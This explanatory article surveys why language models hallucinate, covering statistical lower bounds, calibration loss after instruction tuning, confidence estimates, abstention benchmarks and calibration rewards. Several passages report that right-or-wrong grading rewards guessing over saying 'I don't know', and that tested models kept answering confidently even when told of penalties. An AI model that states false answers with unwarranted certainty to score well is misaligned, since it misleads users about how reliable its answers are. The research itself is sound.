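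Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the total probability of all unseen words. It divides the number of words that appear exactly once by the length of the sample. Here "dog", "and" and "me" appear once, so the estimated chance that the next word is new is 3/10.

This works because each word in the sample can be checked against the other nine as if it were the next word drawn. It is new only if it appeared once in the sample, which is true of three of the ten words. The argument assumes independent draws, which is only roughly true of words, and ten words are far too few for a precise estimate. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of n words.

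The estimate gives a total for the unseen words but no information about which of them will turn up.

### Facts that appeared once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts. Suppose a model trains on a large number of true statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By this estimate, about 20% of future birthday statements will concern someone whose birthday never appeared in training.

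A model that reproduces the patterns of this text will also write about such people roughly 20% of the time. Nothing in its training data indicates their birthdays, so it can do no better than spread its probability over all 365 dates. Each sentence it generates gives one date, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Nearly 20% of its birthday statements are therefore false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

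The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, not overconfident, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is right one time in 365. The errors come from sparse data, combined with a way of generating text that presents a date with a probability of 1/365 as a plain statement.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration for generated text by grouping all statements that have the same probability under the model. The model is calibrated if that probability equals the average probability of the group's statements in real text. With 99% probability over possible training sets, their simplest bound is

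rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The ratio compares how many different true and false statements are possible.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each document states at most one fact. Most importantly, it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule. The bound also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala note that most academic papers appear in several places, so invented references probably have another cause.

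This version of the bound is too weak for the birthday example. With 364 false dates for every true one, the third term is 300/364, or about 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from.

### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter bound that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". If each question has one right answer, chosen at random, then with 99% probability

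error rate ≥ share of questions seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

Here W is the number of possible wrong answers per question, N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of birthdays appear once and δ is zero, the error rate is at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

A more general theorem compares generating valid text with recognising it. Take a test set that is half real text and half random errors, and use the language model as a classifier. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

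generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts and δ is the gap between the model and real text in the total probability of texts above the threshold.

In the proof, twice the classification error rate equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the probability that real text falls below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E, so their share is no larger than the model's total probability of generating them. The probability that real text falls below the threshold is at most δ more than the probability that the model's text does. Text the model generates below the threshold is either another error or a valid text, and V valid texts with probabilities of at most 1/E have a total probability of at most V/E.

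Maximum likelihood training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one suitable factor and rescaling the rest would reduce the log loss. Training a flexible model to a minimum of that loss would already have made this change.

The theorem also covers errors with other causes. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't use the "she" or "he" earlier in a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". If both pronouns are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

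### Objections and a test

These results do not prove that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in their sense because its output would not match the distribution of real text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to stop a model from writing falsehoods. If at most K of U unseen statements are true and all are equally likely to be true, the probability that any particular one is true is at most K/U. A model that writes anything outside its training data will therefore mostly write falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that unseen truths and falsehoods look alike,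 so it hardly applies to statements that a model can work out or check.

Das and Srivastava also note that the framework has no independent definition of truth. For a model trained on samples of Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with word-pair models like the one above, trained on 10,000 lists of film facts. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

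In one experiment, researchers deliberately made a small language model, T5-Small, worse calibrated by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning on invented biographies. False statements fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But with two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The method may also make a model write about the repeated facts too often.

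### Calibration before and after later training

Pretraining fits a model to predict the next token and produces a base model. Developers then train this model further to follow instructions and hold conversations, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of minimising log loss on existing text.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), computed from the probabilities of the answer letters. The tuned models used their normal chat format.

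| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Tuning added 13.1 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE) on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. A model that was right 58% of the time and nearly always certain would have an ECE of about 42%.

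Rewarding correct answers can push a model towards certainty. Suppose answer A is right in 70% of similar cases and answer B in the other 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that chooses A with probability p gets an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1 and the model always chooses A.

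Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested this kind of reward on three post-trained Qwen3 models that were already overconfident. They trained two versions of each model on 500 common-sense questions, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on the letter of the correct answer.

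For the model with 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.8% to 6.0% and raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further, to 83.8%, but lowered the ECE only to 14.8%. These models write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning has usually settled on one option by the time they answer, so they give that option's letter a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

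Supervised fine-tuning helped in this test partly because it trained the model to predict answer letters, and the test measured those predictions. Instruction tuning covers whole conversations, and developers often combine it with reinforcement learning, so its effect can differ.

Even ordinary fine-tuning has mixed effects on confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and compared 12 confidence scores before and after. It measured whether better outputs got higher scores, which is different from calibration. On this measure, 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score got worse and 104 got better.

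### Word probabilities, agreement and stated confidence

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can easily read a language model's confidence from the probability it assigns to each answer letter. Most questions put to a language model have no fixed options, so researchers estimate confidence in one of three ways, each of which has a weakness.

- Word probabilities are the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, often averaged. They also depend on wording. A model might divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" while having no doubt about the city.
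- Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks it repeatedly. If it makes the same mistake every time, agreement is high and the answer is still wrong.
- Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "90% sure", that the model writes on request. The model generates it like any other text, so it need not match either of the other measures.

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared all three on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers. The table gives the ECE for three instruction-tuned models.

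| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Olmo 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 17.3% | 34.1% | 21.2% |
| Agreement between answers | 24.4% | 35.8% | 19.1% |
| Stated confidence | 17.7% | 28.9% | 20.5% |
| Word probabilities from the base model | 3.1% | 11.2% | 2.7% |
| Temperature scaling with labelled answers | 2.3% | 9.0% | 2.9% |

None of the first three sources was best for every model, and all three had large errors. The fourth row shows a remedy that needs no labelled answers. The tuned model writes the answer, and its base model then assigns probabilities to the same words. On TriviaQA, this worked nearly as well as temperature scaling.

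The base model's probabilities were less well calibrated on SQuAD, a set of harder questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 21% to 32%, compared with 6% to 10% for temperature scaling. This was well below the 45% to 60% for the tuned models' own word probabilities, but still far too large for users to rely on the base model's estimates.

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Moving it to the user's message reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 18 points. But they asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong, so any change that lowered confidence in all answers would probably have reduced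 the ECE.

### Answering or abstaining

A model can also decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of the questions it did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future reports that this rate was nearly 90% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, although the model's 57% accuracy was the highest recorded on the test up to then.

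The firm calls this figure a hallucination rate, but it measures how willing a model is to abstain, not how well calibrated it is. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, a model with a rate of 90% answers 36 wrongly and abstains on four, while a model with a rate of 10% answers four wrongly and abstains on 36. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The model with the 90% rate could still be well calibrated if it attached suitably low probabilities to its doubtful answers.

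The usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating in the question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gets 1 point, and abstaining gets 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

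*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The models were told the scoring rule, including the penalty for wrong answers, and they abstained more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This is more direct evidence of overconfidence than a low abstention rate, because the models knew how they would be scored.

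A simple filter had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the filter improved every model's score at every penalty.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

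Bayesian fine-tuning, described earlier, is one way to make a model's probabilities less extreme. Another is to pay for calibration during reinforcement learning. The model states a confidence c after its answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when c equals the answer's chance of being right.

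In practice, it is hard to change a model's behavior with this reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three models to state their confidence in answers to mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

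Training Qwen3-8B with the reward above lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On a harder set of problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model overconfident because it learns only from responses the model produces. If a model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its answers, it rarely tries 0.4, even on questions where 0.4 would earn a better reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

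To remedy this, they add a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, using a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own z (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the 50 targets average 0.4, which is the success rate. Across 16 benchmarks, including general reasoning tasks as well as the mathematics used in training, this first step reduced calibration error for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, with similar accuracy.

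*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice. The target before reasoning is the share of its attempts at the question that succeed, and the target after answering is whether that answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks only once. It also had the lowest ECE on two unfamiliar tests, TriviaQA and GPQA (difficult science questions). On SimpleQA it was competitive but not the best.

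Some of the gains from supervised fine-tuning also carry over to related tasks. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to label requests as safe or unsafe, then tested it on a different collection. Its ECE on the new collection was 6.8%, compared with 15.5% before training and 13.5% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone. But both collections required the same yes-or-no decision, so this was a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to obscure facts.
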